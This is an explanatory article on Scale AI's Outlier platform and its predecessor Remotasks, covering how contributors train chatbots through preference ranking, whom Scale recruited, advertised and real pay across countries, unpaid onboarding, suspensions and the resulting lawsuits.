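# Outlier: how Scale AI recruited graduates, PhDs and professionals to train chatbots

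## Why Scale AI created Outlier beside Remotasks, 2017 to 2024

Outlier is an online platform where freelancers are paid to write, compare and correct AI chatbot answers. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, created it in 2023 to recruit people for their education or profession, including writers, students, programmers, lawyers and people with doctorates. Scale calls them contributors and hires them as independent contractors. Each task is a single job, such as ranking two answers. Scale groups tasks into projects, each for one customer and with its own instructions, entry tests and pay rate.

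Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. The company first sold labelled images used to train self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians and road signs. According to *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, a late 2024 profile in Fast Company Middle East, Scale had begun working with OpenAI about three years earlier on the methods that refine systems like ChatGPT. By late 2024, its customers also included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The shift from labelling images to training chatbots changed what Scale needed from the people it hired.

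### How a preference becomes training data

*Now hiring*, an April 2024 New York Times article by Lu, divides the work of chatbot trainers into two kinds. In supervised learning, a person writes a good answer and the model learns to imitate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes the answers and a person judges them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the pH of hydrochloric acid at a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre, and it gives two answers. Answer A puts the concentration straight into the textbook formula, pH = −log₁₀[H⁺], and gets exactly 8. Answer B also counts the hydrogen ions from the water itself, about 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, or ten times what the acid adds, and gets about 6.98. A contributor who knows chemistry picks B at once, because a pH of 8 is alkaline and adding acid to water cannot make it alkaline. Without that knowledge, a contributor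 sees two confident calculations, of which A is shorter and easier to follow.

The contributor's choice leaves a small record: the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. In the standard version of RLHF, the developer gathers a great many such records and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. A formula ties the scores to the choices:

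P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a contributor prefers B is one half. If B leads by one point, it is about 0.73, and if B leads by two, about 0.88. The developer adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices that contributors made, then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure doesn't check the chemistry, so if the contributor had preferred A, it would have pushed the chatbot towards a pH of 8.

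The same problem arises in law. If a user asks whether a spoken agreement to sell a house binds the seller, a chatbot may reply that a contract needs only offer, acceptance and consideration. A rater without legal training could easily prefer that fluent answer to a longer one that starts from the general US rule that a contract for land needs a signed document, and then works through the exceptions.

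Scale makes the same case to its customers. "The domain experts are incredibly important for this sort of work," its field chief technology officer, Vijay Karunamurthy, told Fast Company Middle East. In a holiday-season post thanking its contributors, Scale listed chemistry, law, mathematics and history among the fields that models need people to cover. Scale earns its money by supplying such people, so its word alone is weak evidence. The pH example suggests that the claim is sound for questions where a layman cannot see the error. The claim is weaker for tasks such as judging whether a letter is polite, and Outlier handled general writing too. In an Outlier advert titled *English Tutor (Tier 1)*, Scale sought people to rank model responses, write and rewrite prompts, and check text for factual accuracy. It listed experience as a writer or editor, or study towards a degree in a writing-related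 subject, as desirable.

### Remotasks and its critics

Scale's first large workforce did tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in video frames, which takes patience and clear instructions but isn't helped by a doctorate. In 2017 Scale launched Remotasks, a website for these workers. A 2022 investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center attributed Scale's early growth to its speed and low prices, "thanks mainly to raw manpower".

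The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023), reported from Cagayan de Oro in the southern Philippines, sharply criticised the pay on Remotasks. The platform then claimed more than 240,000 workers, known as taskers. Former employees put at least 10,000 of them in the Philippines, and the great majority of Scale's workforce lived in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Of 36 current and former freelancers the newspaper interviewed, all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for completed tasks. One woman said she spent four hours on a task that should have earned $2 and received 30 cents. A former staff member of Scale's Philippine affiliate said rates on some projects had fallen from $10 a task to less than one cent. Workers dated the drop to 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela.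 Many taskers said they often earned far below the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, though they sometimes earned more.

The newspaper's reporters gained access to an internal Remotasks messaging platform, where supervisors often posted notices of late or missing payments. Anna Franko, a Scale spokesperson, told the newspaper that delays or interruptions to payment were "exceedingly rare". The Oxford Internet Institute, which scores work platforms on labour standards, gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 that year. Franko said Scale was disappointed in the assessment and proud of the work it offered.

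Ten days after the article, Scale AI published *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a short statement disputing what it called "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations". Scale wrote that it worked with the Global Living Wage Coalition and that its economists reviewed pay every quarter against local costs such as rent, healthcare and transport. It also cited an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, in which nearly 75% rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5 and over 80% rated the work's flexibility at least 4.

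That reply largely fails to address the complaint about unpaid work. Scale gave no hourly figure for any country and did not explain how it had chosen its respondents, who would amount to about 2% of the taskers it claimed. Taskers who liked the flexible hours could also still be waiting for last month's pay. The 36 people in the newspaper's report were not a random sample either, but payment records and internal messages supported what they said.

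In the same statement, Scale said Remotasks did not carry its parent's name because it had been set up as a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality". This is plausible, since an AI developer may not want rivals to learn what it is training, but a separate brand hides Scale from the workers more than it hides the customer. According to Fast Company Middle East, Scale also reportedly gave big technology companies code names, so freelancers often did not know whose model they were training. The Oxford researchers had already criticised Scale in 2022 for "obfuscating" its labour process.

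### Why a second platform, and when

Scale says it created Outlier for a different reason. Zhu (2024) wrote in *A New Era of Outlier* that the growth of generative AI in 2023 created a demand for data "requiring expertise across all domains of human knowledge", which "spurred the creation of Outlier". Xiaote Zhu was announcing her appointment as Outlier's first general manager, so this is an official account, written more than a year after the event. Outlier similarly says on its website that advanced models need knowledge that "traditional crowdsourcing platforms can't provide", and Remotasks was a platform of that kind.

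The need for expertise explains the new recruits better than the new brand, since Scale could have opened a section for specialists inside Remotasks. Perhaps it thought a chemist with a doctorate would not answer an advert from a site known for low-paid piecework, and perhaps it wanted some distance from the criticism. Neither Zhu nor the September 2023 statement gives either motive, and the dates only weakly support the second. Outlier's privacy policy is dated after the Oxford criticism of 2022 but three months before the Washington Post's report.

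That policy is also the earliest sign of the platform. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) is dated May 15, 2023, and was last updated on July 1, 2024. A company can draft a policy well before it admits its first worker, so this date may be earlier than the launch. The earliest dated evidence of someone working there is a review on Handshake, a jobs site for students and graduates, by a software developer in Arcata, California, whose entry is for December 2023. By then Outlier had a coding interview, quizzes and training for each project, Slack channels with team leaders, and a "Platinum coding team" whose members were supposed to work 15 hours a week. With all this in place, it had probably been running for some time. Outlier therefore launched between May and December 2023, most likely before the last weeks of the year. The *English Tutor* advert does not narrow the range, since it shows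 only how long ago Scale reposted it.

Scale calls the platform Outlier, while the employer-review site Glassdoor lists it as Outlier AI and Handshake listed it as "Outlier (Scale AI)". Its early web address was tryoutlier.com. The July 2024 version of the privacy policy still gives that address for the website, but one of the contact emails ends in outlier.ai, the platform's current address. An unrelated business-analytics company used outlier.ai before. The investment firm SV Angel has a page for that company, which was founded in 2015 and shut down in 2022. A directory entry that gives 2015 as Outlier's founding year describes the analytics firm.

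### The two platforms compared

Remotasks and Outlier sought different workers and also paid them differently. Remotasks told its workers, "You're paid per accepted task" (NTV Kenya, *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*). However, in a Remotasks advert for Mexico, Scale AI offered $125 a week to people available for 40 hours, or about $3.13 an hour, provided their work met quality standards. It asked for advanced English and at least six months of customer-service or general work experience, and counted playing video games as an advantage. Outlier advertised hourly pay, and its *English Tutor* advert gave an average of $15 for English writers in the United States. Because the two adverts cover different countries and different work, the difference in pay does not show how much Scale valued a degree.

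| | Remotasks | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Labelling images, video and driving data; some writing and chatbot training | Writing, ranking and correcting chatbot answers |
| People sought | Gig workers with good English and computer skills | Writers, students, graduates, PhDs, professionals, speakers of particular languages |
| Regions | Mainly Asia, Africa and Latin America | Worldwide, with heavy recruitment in the United States |
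| Unit of pay | Usually the accepted task; a weekly sum in the Mexican advert | Usually the hour, sometimes at a lower rate for onboarding and overtime |
| Branding | Its own name, apart from Scale's | Its own name, with Scale's often beside it |
| Contracting company | Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and its subsidiaries | Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and its subsidiaries |

The two columns agree only in the last row. Smart Ecosystem, Inc. is a Scale affiliate, and the privacy policy uses "Outlier" as another name for it and its affiliates. One of these is Smart Ecosystem Philippines, Inc., which Scale set up in 2019 to run Remotasks in the Philippines. Scale AI's *Personnel, Applicant, and Candidate Privacy Policy* (2024) excludes people who do tasks as contractors of Smart Ecosystem and directs them to the Remotasks or Outlier policy. Scale later covered both websites in one document, its *Privacy Policy*.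 A California court also made no distinction between Remotasks and Outlier when it gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement over the workers' status as contractors. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a summary by the law firm King & Siegel, the class includes everyone in California who worked as a contributor for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, between December 2020 and February 2026.

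The work on the two platforms also overlapped. Filipino taskers were already editing text for language models like ChatGPT when The Washington Post visited in 2023. In Kenya, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) listed copywriting and AI model training among the platform's ordinary jobs, alongside media labelling. Scale had therefore already been giving freelancers chatbot work through Remotasks, and Outlier offered such work through a separate platform aimed at different people.

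Some people recruited for Outlier found themselves working for Remotasks. A data scientist in Medford, Oregon, wrote in a Handshake review for March 2024 that Scale had recruited them for Outlier but that the contract was for Remotasks. "This is not even the actual company," the reviewer wrote. The reviewer was angry and accused Scale of suspending the account on payday after a full week's work, but the detail about the contract fits a single company being behind both brands. Another worker took this for granted in Glassdoor's *Passive-aggressive* (2024), a review from the same month, writing of "remotasks/outlier/scale-AI (same company)".

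### Remotasks withdraws, and some workers move

That March Remotasks also left several countries. Kenyan workers received an email saying the platform was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024" (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). The email gave no specific reason but promised payment for completed work. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan also lost access, according to Gold's Computerworld summary of a report by the news site Rest of World. Many found out only when they tried to log in. Remotasks had also blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

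The company's explanations do not match. A spokesperson cited "enhanced security protocols" to Rest of World and blamed an administrative error for the failure to warn people. AFP (2025) later reported that Kenya's association of data labellers was considering legal action over unpaid earnings. In the same report, Remotasks' parent company acknowledged a smaller presence in Kenya but said it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Individual misconduct does not seem to explain an email that ended service for the whole country.

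In 2024 the Data Workers' Inquiry published testimony that may explain part of the dispute over money. Kenyan workers said that AirTM, the payment service that held their earnings, froze their accounts, citing claims that they had obtained the Remotasks funds improperly, and sent the money back to Remotasks. If so, the company could say it had paid even though the workers never got the money. Nobody has settled whether the claims of impropriety were true.

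There is little evidence that Scale was closing Remotasks in order to fill Outlier. The clearest account of a transfer is Glassdoor's *Obnoxious* (2024), an anonymous review by someone who joined Remotasks around August 2023 and whom the company later moved to Outlier. The reviewer wrote that experienced taskers had to start again and that more than 60 completed training sessions counted for little. Bonuses that had made the unpaid waiting tolerable disappeared, and the reviewer now spent over half their time on training and technical faults, but said that Scale had always paid what it owed. One review is not enough to establish how many others made the move, or whether Scale offered places on Outlier to the people it had cut off in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

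Some people in those countries may have looked for another way to get onto Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation into the black market for accounts, traced one seller to a WhatsApp group that had a Kenyan number and offered access to Outlier. The group was called "Remotask Accounts", but AlgorithmWatch found no sign of an official link to Remotasks. By the end of 2024 Remotasks was the smaller of Scale's two platforms. Its freelancers, mostly outside the United States, still labelled images for computer vision and self-driving cars.

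## Who Outlier recruited and what pay it advertised, 2023 to early 2025

Scale was looking for educated writers before it put Outlier's name on its adverts. According to Business Insider's *You can earn up to $25 an hour training AI to write* (May 9, 2023), the company wanted people to work in languages including Spanish, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Persian. It preferred translators and professional writers, but people with a humanities or writing degree, finished or not, could also apply. Recruits had to work at least 20 hours a week. Spanish-language writers could earn $18.50 an hour in Spain and $25 in the United States.

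Scale AI's *AI Training for Creative Writers (English, Japanese & Hindi)*, which the business news site Quartz dates to the same month, had stricter requirements. Applicants needed a master's degree or doctorate in any subject, plus professional writing experience, and had to live in the United States, Japan or India. They would rank AI responses, write short stories and check facts for $25 to $50 an hour, depending on education and experience. Scale offered a standard data worker in Japanese only $13.98 an hour, according to *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets*, a Rest of World article from that September.

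Scale AI's *PhD Data Partner, Contract* offered a flat $50 an hour to people who had finished a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, engineering, or a natural or social science. They would write and answer prompts in their own field for at least three weeks. The advert is undated and does not mention Outlier, and the contract was with Smart Ecosystem. Its description of Scale, including a "recently raised" $325 million, matches the creative writers' advert word for word, so the best estimate of its date is spring 2023, shortly before Outlier's launch or right at the start of it.

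That date is uncertain because Scale reused its text freely. The same description ends another undated advert, Scale AI's *AI Training for Data Science & Programmers Experts*, which offered pay by the task, equivalent to $32 to $45 an hour. Scale had evidently adapted this advert from one for writers, since the sample tasks for programmers still included writing a short story.

### Where Scale looked for people

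By 2024 Scale was posting adverts in bulk under Outlier's name on Wellfound, a jobs board for start-ups. Wellfound's *Jobs at Scale AI* shows openings from about August of that year in neuroscience, pharmacy, chemical engineering, architecture and energy, and Scale's listings filled at least 32 pages. Scale was still working from templates, and an advert titled "Biology Expertise Sought for AI Training" asked for "talented accounting and tax experts". By about October, Wellfound also had Outlier adverts for chemists and philosophers, and a vacancy on Scale's own staff for a product manager who would "grow the workforce (creative writers, physics PhD's, coders etc)".

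Scale reached students through Handshake, a jobs site hosted by their universities. On its Handshake page, Outlier invited people with writing experience or "deep expertise in your field". Its recruiters also messaged people directly on Handshake and LinkedIn, and contributors told their friends. A message through a university's jobs site probably looks more trustworthy than an advert on a public board.

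The number of people this brought in depends on who is counted. On November 1, 2024, Zhu wrote that "tens of thousands" of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year. Scale AI wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in its holiday-season post soon afterwards. The larger number may include people who signed up in earlier years or who earned little or nothing.

### What counted as an expert

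Scale AI's *Economics Expertise Sought for AI Training*, from about August 2024, offered $30 to $50 an hour for writing economics questions and answers and for checking and ranking a model's responses. *Finance Expertise Sought for AI Training*, from about July 2024, has almost the same text but offered $20 to $40. Both listed a bachelor's degree in the subject or a related one as an example of "desirable expertise", alongside professional experience. A new economics graduate could apply as an expert, and the word "desirable" did not rule out people without the degree.

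Those ranges covered only what Scale called core project work. In small print repeated in many adverts, Scale said that rates varied with expertise, skills assessment, location and project needs, and that people with PhDs might get more. Lower rates might apply to "non-core work", such as initial project onboarding or project overtime. Some projects also offered incentive payments.

Lower rates for onboarding could pull a person's average hourly pay below the advertised range. Suppose an economist spends four hours on onboarding at $15 an hour, then eight hours on core tasks at $30. The average is (4 × 15 + 8 × 30) / 12 = $25 an hour, although the advertised range starts at $30. The $15 is an invented figure because Scale did not include the lower rates in these adverts.

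Writers' advertised pay depended only loosely on their qualifications. Scale AI's *AI Content Trainer*, an advert for college students from about early November 2024, offered $25 to $35 an hour in the United States. Applicants needed only to be studying for an associate degree, a two-year college qualification, in a writing-related subject. Scale AI's *AI Writing Evaluator (Tier 1)*, from around the same autumn, listed the same tasks and desirable expertise, but the average pay was $15 an hour. Scale did not define its tiers in the adverts. Perhaps the skills test decided who got which rate, or perhaps Scale was short of writers in November and raised its offer.

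A third advert for the same kind of work, Scale AI's *Part-time AI Writing Evaluator*, offered $15 to $35, a range that includes both rates. Scale wanted a bachelor's degree, finished or in progress, from "a selective institution". In a version with exchange rates from October 24, 2024, it asked only for "an accredited institution", which describes most American colleges. Scale called recruits "English writing experts" in all of these adverts, including the one for students.

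In the holiday-season post, Scale AI reported that 79% of its US contributors had a bachelor's degree and that, "of those", 22% had a master's degree and 8% a PhD. Read literally, the last two percentages apply only to the graduates, so about 17% of all US contributors had a master's degree and about 6% had a PhD. But Scale may have meant 22% and 8% of all US contributors.

Scale also described the 79% as "more than triple the rate of the U.S. adult population". More than a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, so the rate is closer to double. Scale would get triple only by comparing all its contributors with degrees to Americans whose highest degree is a bachelor's. It did not say how many contributors it had counted or whether it had checked their degrees.

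### Journalists on Outlier

Andrew Deck interviewed local reporters, photojournalists and radio journalists across the United States for Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (February 2025). Recruiters had approached some of them, and others had heard of Outlier from colleagues. None had known before 2024 that such work existed.

Carla McCanna finished a master's degree at Northwestern University's journalism school in August 2024. In December an Outlier recruiter messaged her on Handshake to say her skills suited a "writing expert role", although she had never worked with data or in technology. Within a couple of months she was working close to full time on the platform at about $35 an hour, and it had become her main source of income. She still wanted a staff writing job, but thousands of people were applying for the ones she saw on LinkedIn. Several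 of her former classmates were also looking for work and asked her for the details.

Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in Glendale, California, had found a post on LinkedIn that spring. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. Working in half-hour blocks, she read real, anonymised conversations with products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT and rated the model's responses against a rubric. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checked that it covered the experience in the job description, made grammatical sense and had the right tone. If a user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she checked that the answer addressed it and agreed with current thinking. She looked up anything scientific or mathematical. Some conversations were explicit, and she was told to flag those instead of rating them.

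The other contributors also spent much of their time checking facts, including looking for claims a model had invented or taken from a poor source. Many compared it to spot-checking a news story for wrong names and figures. Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, told Nieman Lab that journalists made "great general contributors" because of their reading and writing skills, and that flexible remote work tended to suit them. Scale therefore wanted them more as generalists than for knowledge of a particular field. Osborne added that Scale was changing the title "fact checker" in its listings to "AI trainer" to make clear that the job was not content moderation.

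Money was the main reason people gave for joining. American news organisations cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024, 59% more than the year before. Cory Clark, a reporter and photojournalist in Philadelphia for over a decade, could no longer easily support his family on freelance assignments. He stopped seeking them in 2024 to work for Outlier, but that summer he struggled to find projects on the platform and had to take another part-time job.

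Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Wichita, Kansas, turned down the work after a recruiter messaged her on LinkedIn in February 2024. She posted a screenshot on Twitter and joked that the company was offering to pay her to make her own job obsolete, though she later told Deck that she didn't expect AI to replace her as a local reporter. When McCanna's friends raised the same worry, she replied that the work had shown her how much the models still needed people. Clark told other journalists that AI was coming either way, perhaps as "an eventual replacement for us", but still encouraged them to sign up.

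These interviews are too few to show what a typical journalist earned. McCanna's $35 an hour and Partika's $17 to $20 both fall within the $15 to $35 that Scale advertised to writers in the United States. But an hourly rate is a poor guide to earnings when a worker has no tasks to do, as happened to Clark in the summer.

### Pay by country

Outlier also recruited widely abroad. The contributors in Scale's holiday-season post include an actor and teacher in Peru, a software engineer in Germany with a doctorate in computer science, and an English teacher in Brazil who worked on Outlier as a linguist.

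Scale largely converted its US rates into local currency for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In its Tier 1 writing advert, Scale dated the conversion August 29, 2024, and offered British contributors "up to £11" an hour, below the adult minimum wage of £11.44 at the time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* criticised Outlier for openly advertising British work below the minimum wage, which had by then risen to £12.21. The minimum wage does not cover people who are genuinely self-employed, and Scale treated its contributors as self-employed.

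Scale usually set a lower rate in poorer countries, which can be checked by comparing several of its adverts from the autumn of 2024. For mathematics, *Mathematics Expertise Sought for AI Training* gives the US rate and *STEM Educator (non-US)* gives the rate abroad, with identical requirements. For writing, *AI English Writing Evaluator (South Africa)* matches the part-time US advert. For coding, *Coding Expertise for AI Training* has Indian and British versions, *Coding Expertise for AI Training Remote* covers Latin America, and a separate advert covers the US.

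| Work | Hourly rate in the United States | Hourly rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | $30 to $50 | Up to $17 |
| English writing | $15 to $35 | South Africa: $9.75 to $22.75 |
| Coding | Averages of $20.50 to $32.50 (Tier 3) | India: average $13.75; Britain: average £23 (Tier 2); Latin America: about $11 to $32 |

Scale's highest rate for mathematicians in the non-US advert was little more than half its lowest US rate. Yet British mathematicians could get £22 to £37 by answering the other advert, where Scale had converted the US range to pounds. Both ends of the South African range are exactly 65% of the US figures, so Scale probably multiplied its US rates by a fixed factor for that country. This fits AlgorithmWatch's finding that companies such as Outlier pay what is customary in each country.

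Coding rates varied more. British coders earned more than twice as much as Indian coders on average, and Scale asked both for the same education and programming languages. Some of the gap may reflect skill, because Scale placed the British coders in Tier 2 and gave no tier for the Indian ones. The top rate in Latin America nearly equalled the top US average, but Scale expected applicants to be available 40 hours a week. In the same advert, Scale also promised that they could work whenever they liked.

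Writers in some languages were offered far less. Scale AI's job listing *AI Training for Turkish Writers* offered $3.24 to $4.51 an hour to people who lived in Turkey or had spent at least two years there. The listing did not name Outlier, and Quartz found the same Turkish rate on Remotasks in September 2023, along with $15.50 for Catalan. Outlier's own *Remote AI Trainer for Hindi Writers* has a base rate of $5 to $7.50, with less for onboarding, and its *Remote AI Training for Hindi Writers*, from early 2025, gives an average of $7.50. Both rates are below the general range of $10 to $50 in an undated guide on Outlier's website.

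This is partly because Scale asked less of these writers. In the Turkish advert and the earlier Hindi one, it listed degrees and professional experience but stressed that they were not "must-have qualifications". Tech.co's *Outlier AI Jobs*, a guide to the roles open in early 2025, likewise describes language writing as having a low barrier to entry, with applicants needing native proficiency and the ability to follow detailed instructions. In May 2023, by contrast, Scale had offered at least $25 an hour to Hindi creative writers with a master's degree or doctorate, and accepted applicants from India.

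### Expert Match

In her November 2024 announcement, Zhu wrote that Scale was testing Expert Match, a feature that would let customers choose contributors themselves. According to Scale AI's product page, *Expert Match*, a customer searches by skills, experience, education and availability, reads the qualifications of the matches, makes a shortlist, screens it and sends invitations. Scale vets the contributors beforehand, and they can accept or decline invitations.

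A degree could already help a contributor get a higher rate from Scale. Expert Match also let customers filter contributors by degree, so a PhD might bring more invitations too. Generalists without a degree might lose work, though they could still appear in searches for skills or experience. Zhu presented the feature as a way to give contributors more work, which Clark had lacked that summer. Zhu did not disclose how many customers were trying it.

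## Joining, testing and getting paid, 2023 to spring 2025

Contributors had to pass Outlier's own checks before a customer could choose them through Expert Match. Outlier's website has the fullest list of these checks, but the available version dates from August 2026 and still contained a web designer's placeholder text. For earlier years, most of the evidence comes from contributors, through two reviews on Handshake and interviews by AlgorithmWatch, whose reporters contacted over 200 data workers and spoke at length with more than 50, some of whom worked for Outlier's competitors. Scale AI's post *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (April 2025) also describes a few steps.

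| Step | What it involved | Pay | What could stop a contributor | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and CV | Contact, tax and payment details; a CV and LinkedIn profile | None mentioned | Lacking an ID or phone from the country of residence | AlgorithmWatch; the CV and LinkedIn profile only Outlier, in 2026 |
| Skills | Importing and reviewing a list of skills | None mentioned | Lacking the expertise for a role | Only Outlier, in 2026 |
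| Identity check | A photo ID, sometimes requested again later | None mentioned | A failed or unfinished check | A contributor in 2023; Outlier in 2026 |
| Skill tests | A coding interview in 2023; later, screenings by field | None mentioned | Failing | A contributor in 2023; Scale AI in 2025 |
| Waiting for a project | Days or longer without tasks | None | No suitable project | Contributors |
| Project onboarding | Reading, quizzes, sometimes videos | A lower rate or nothing | The project ending or never starting | Contributors; Scale's adverts for the lower rate |
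| Tasks | Writing or judging answers against a timer | Core rate, then less, then sometimes nothing | Suspension for an alleged breach of policy | Contributors |
| Peer review | Other contributors' feedback on the work | Not stated | Not stated | Scale AI in 2025 |
| Payment | A weekly payday | Earnings for the week | Suspension before payday | Contributors; Outlier in 2026 |

Outlier estimated in 2026 that all the sign-up steps before project onboarding took 30 to 90 minutes. The software developer in Arcata, who joined by December 2023, advised applicants to prepare for the coding interview with the easy problems on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. After starting work, the developer sometimes had to send in a photo of an ID card and wait a few hours before continuing.

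Passing these checks did not guarantee tasks. The Arcata developer ran out of tasks when a project ended or a model went down, and it could take a few days to get another project. An American student in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that tasks came only once a week. A language worker in Portugal sometimes got an email at about one in the morning announcing new tasks, but other people had taken them all by breakfast.

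Each new project had its own onboarding. Scale warned in its adverts of lower rates for this stage, but workers in Portugal, the United States, Britain, Argentina and Germany told AlgorithmWatch that training and meetings were mostly unpaid. A man in Brighton whom AlgorithmWatch calls John joined in December 2024, shortly before starting a PhD in literature. He spent two hours preparing for a project that turned out not to be happening.

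A timer made by the software company Hubstaff recorded contributors' working time during tasks. They could pause it to go to the toilet, but Outlier did not pay for the break. If a task took longer than its allotted time, they could abandon it or carry on at a reduced rate. Some projects had a further limit, after which contributors got nothing for the task. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher could fix only one before time ran out, and faced getting no pay. Limits like these make an hourly rate work much like a price per task, which is how Remotasks usually paid.

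### What unpaid time does to an hourly rate

If a contributor earns a core rate *w* for *p* paid hours and also puts in *u* unpaid hours, the real hourly pay is:

w × p / (p + u)

John started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, he earned about $11.25 an hour, well below the minimum. The real figure may be lower, because any overtime paid less than $15.

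With the same split, a specialist on $40 an hour would effectively earn $30. AlgorithmWatch also cites a worse split, of 14.8 paid and 7.8 unpaid hours a week, which would reduce $40 to about $26. It attributes those hours only to "a 2022 study" of workers in the Global South, and doesn't name the study or the platform or say how many people were interviewed. Outlier did not exist in 2022, so the $26 is an illustration, not an estimate of what its specialists earned.

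Fairwork (2022), the Oxford-based project that scored Remotasks, provides firmer evidence about this kind of work in general. It surveyed 613 workers in 84 countries on 15 platforms, including Remotasks. On average, they spent over 8.5 hours a week on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking qualification tests. Almost a third had completed a task and received nothing for it. Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample, and the survey predates Outlier.

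Some Outlier contributors put their real pay much lower than John's. Counting unpaid time, they estimated that they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, $7 in Germany and less than $5 in the United States. For an American writer on $15 an hour, the bottom of Scale's advertised range, real pay of $5 would mean that two of every three hours were unpaid. That could happen to someone who trained for several projects and got few tasks from any of them. These figures are workers' own rough estimates, not averages.

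### Late payments and suspensions

American contributors also complained that pay rates changed without explanation, according to *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data*, a September 2024 article in the business magazine Inc. That June, Inc. had already reported cases of non-payment at Outlier, when the company was advertising hundreds of openings. For the September article, the magazine interviewed eight people who had worked for Outlier, Remotasks or both. "You have no manager, you have nobody to help you," one Outlier contributor said. One Outlier Slack channel had 107,000 members.

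Most of the article concerned Bulba Ice, a Remotasks project that offered small businesses up to $700 for each set of data about their trade. Dawn Alderson, who owned a hair salon near Philadelphia, received $2,100 for three datasets and then submitted 37 more over one weekend in January 2024. By March she and others were asking on Slack about late payments. Many of those who complained lost access to the channel, and another participant said Remotasks had deactivated at least 50 accounts. Three weeks later Remotasks rejected all 37 of Alderson's datasets for repeating questions, though she said a manager had told her this was allowed. She believed Remotasks owed her $25,000.

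A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that an unexpected number of submissions had slowed the review. The spokesperson said the company had contacted every participant and paid in full for "eligible datasets". Several participants denied that anyone had contacted them individually. Remotasks paid only for data that its client accepted, and the client could decide after seeing it, so paying for "eligible" datasets left most of the dispute unresolved. An anonymous participant who had reported the project to a federal watchdog thought Scale had eventually paid most of the money, but only under pressure.

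Outlier contributors described suspensions similarly. The data scientist in Oregon who accused Scale of suspending accounts on payday had been paid without trouble the week before, when there were only a few tasks. A contributor in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared pairs of answers for about five hours a day over three days. While waiting for $20 to $30, they received an email alleging a policy breach, lost their account and were paid nothing. In *I think this company is a SCAM*, posted on Glassdoor in March 2024, the writer complained of many wasted hours and late pay.

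These accounts don't establish how often Scale withheld money. People who had broken the rules might leave that out, and people who were paid on time had less reason to write a review. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about wage theft, the company replied without answering the specific questions. In 2022 Fairwork had credited Remotasks with a procedure for appealing disciplinary decisions and a way to reach a human representative. The contributor in India contacted Outlier about the suspension but reported getting no proper response.

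### The lawsuits and the Labor Department

Scale's use of independent contractors is central to the legal disputes because California gives employees, but not contractors, a right to a minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, challenged this practice in December 2024 with a class action in San Francisco against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and senior executives including Wang.

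According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse pay when work ran over the time limit. He also complained of unpaid training, and AlgorithmWatch noted that its interviewees described the same practices. Scale agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million, and the latest known step is the court's preliminary approval. The settlement does not establish that McKinney was an employee or that his account of the algorithm was correct.

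Two other California suits date from the same months. In October 2024, workers sued Scale, Outlier and HireArt in federal court, alleging that the companies had dismissed more than 500 people without the required 60 days' notice. In January 2025, an annotator in San Diego sued for unpaid overtime and pay for missed rest periods. AlgorithmWatch described both suits later in 2025 but reported no outcome for either. The McKinney settlement may also cover the annotator, who was a California contributor.

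On May 9, 2025, Chloe Agape of New York City filed another proposed class action over wages against Scale and HireArt. She was not a typical contributor, as she had started as a contractor in November 2023 and later moved into full-time hourly and then salaried work. The local news site Gazetteer SF reported the filing but no ruling. It also reported that on the same day the US Labor Department had dropped its investigation of Scale, which had begun under President Biden. Inc. reported in 2024 that the department had also declined to look into the whistleblower's complaint about Bulba Ice. Neither decision was a finding that Scale paid people properly.

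### Whether the checks found experts

Scale told its customers that expert feedback was worth paying for, but internal documents leaked to Inc. describe its trouble supplying that feedback for "Bulba Experts", a project in which specialists were supposed to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the project received large amounts of what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, an article on the technology site Futurism that summarizes Inc.'s report.

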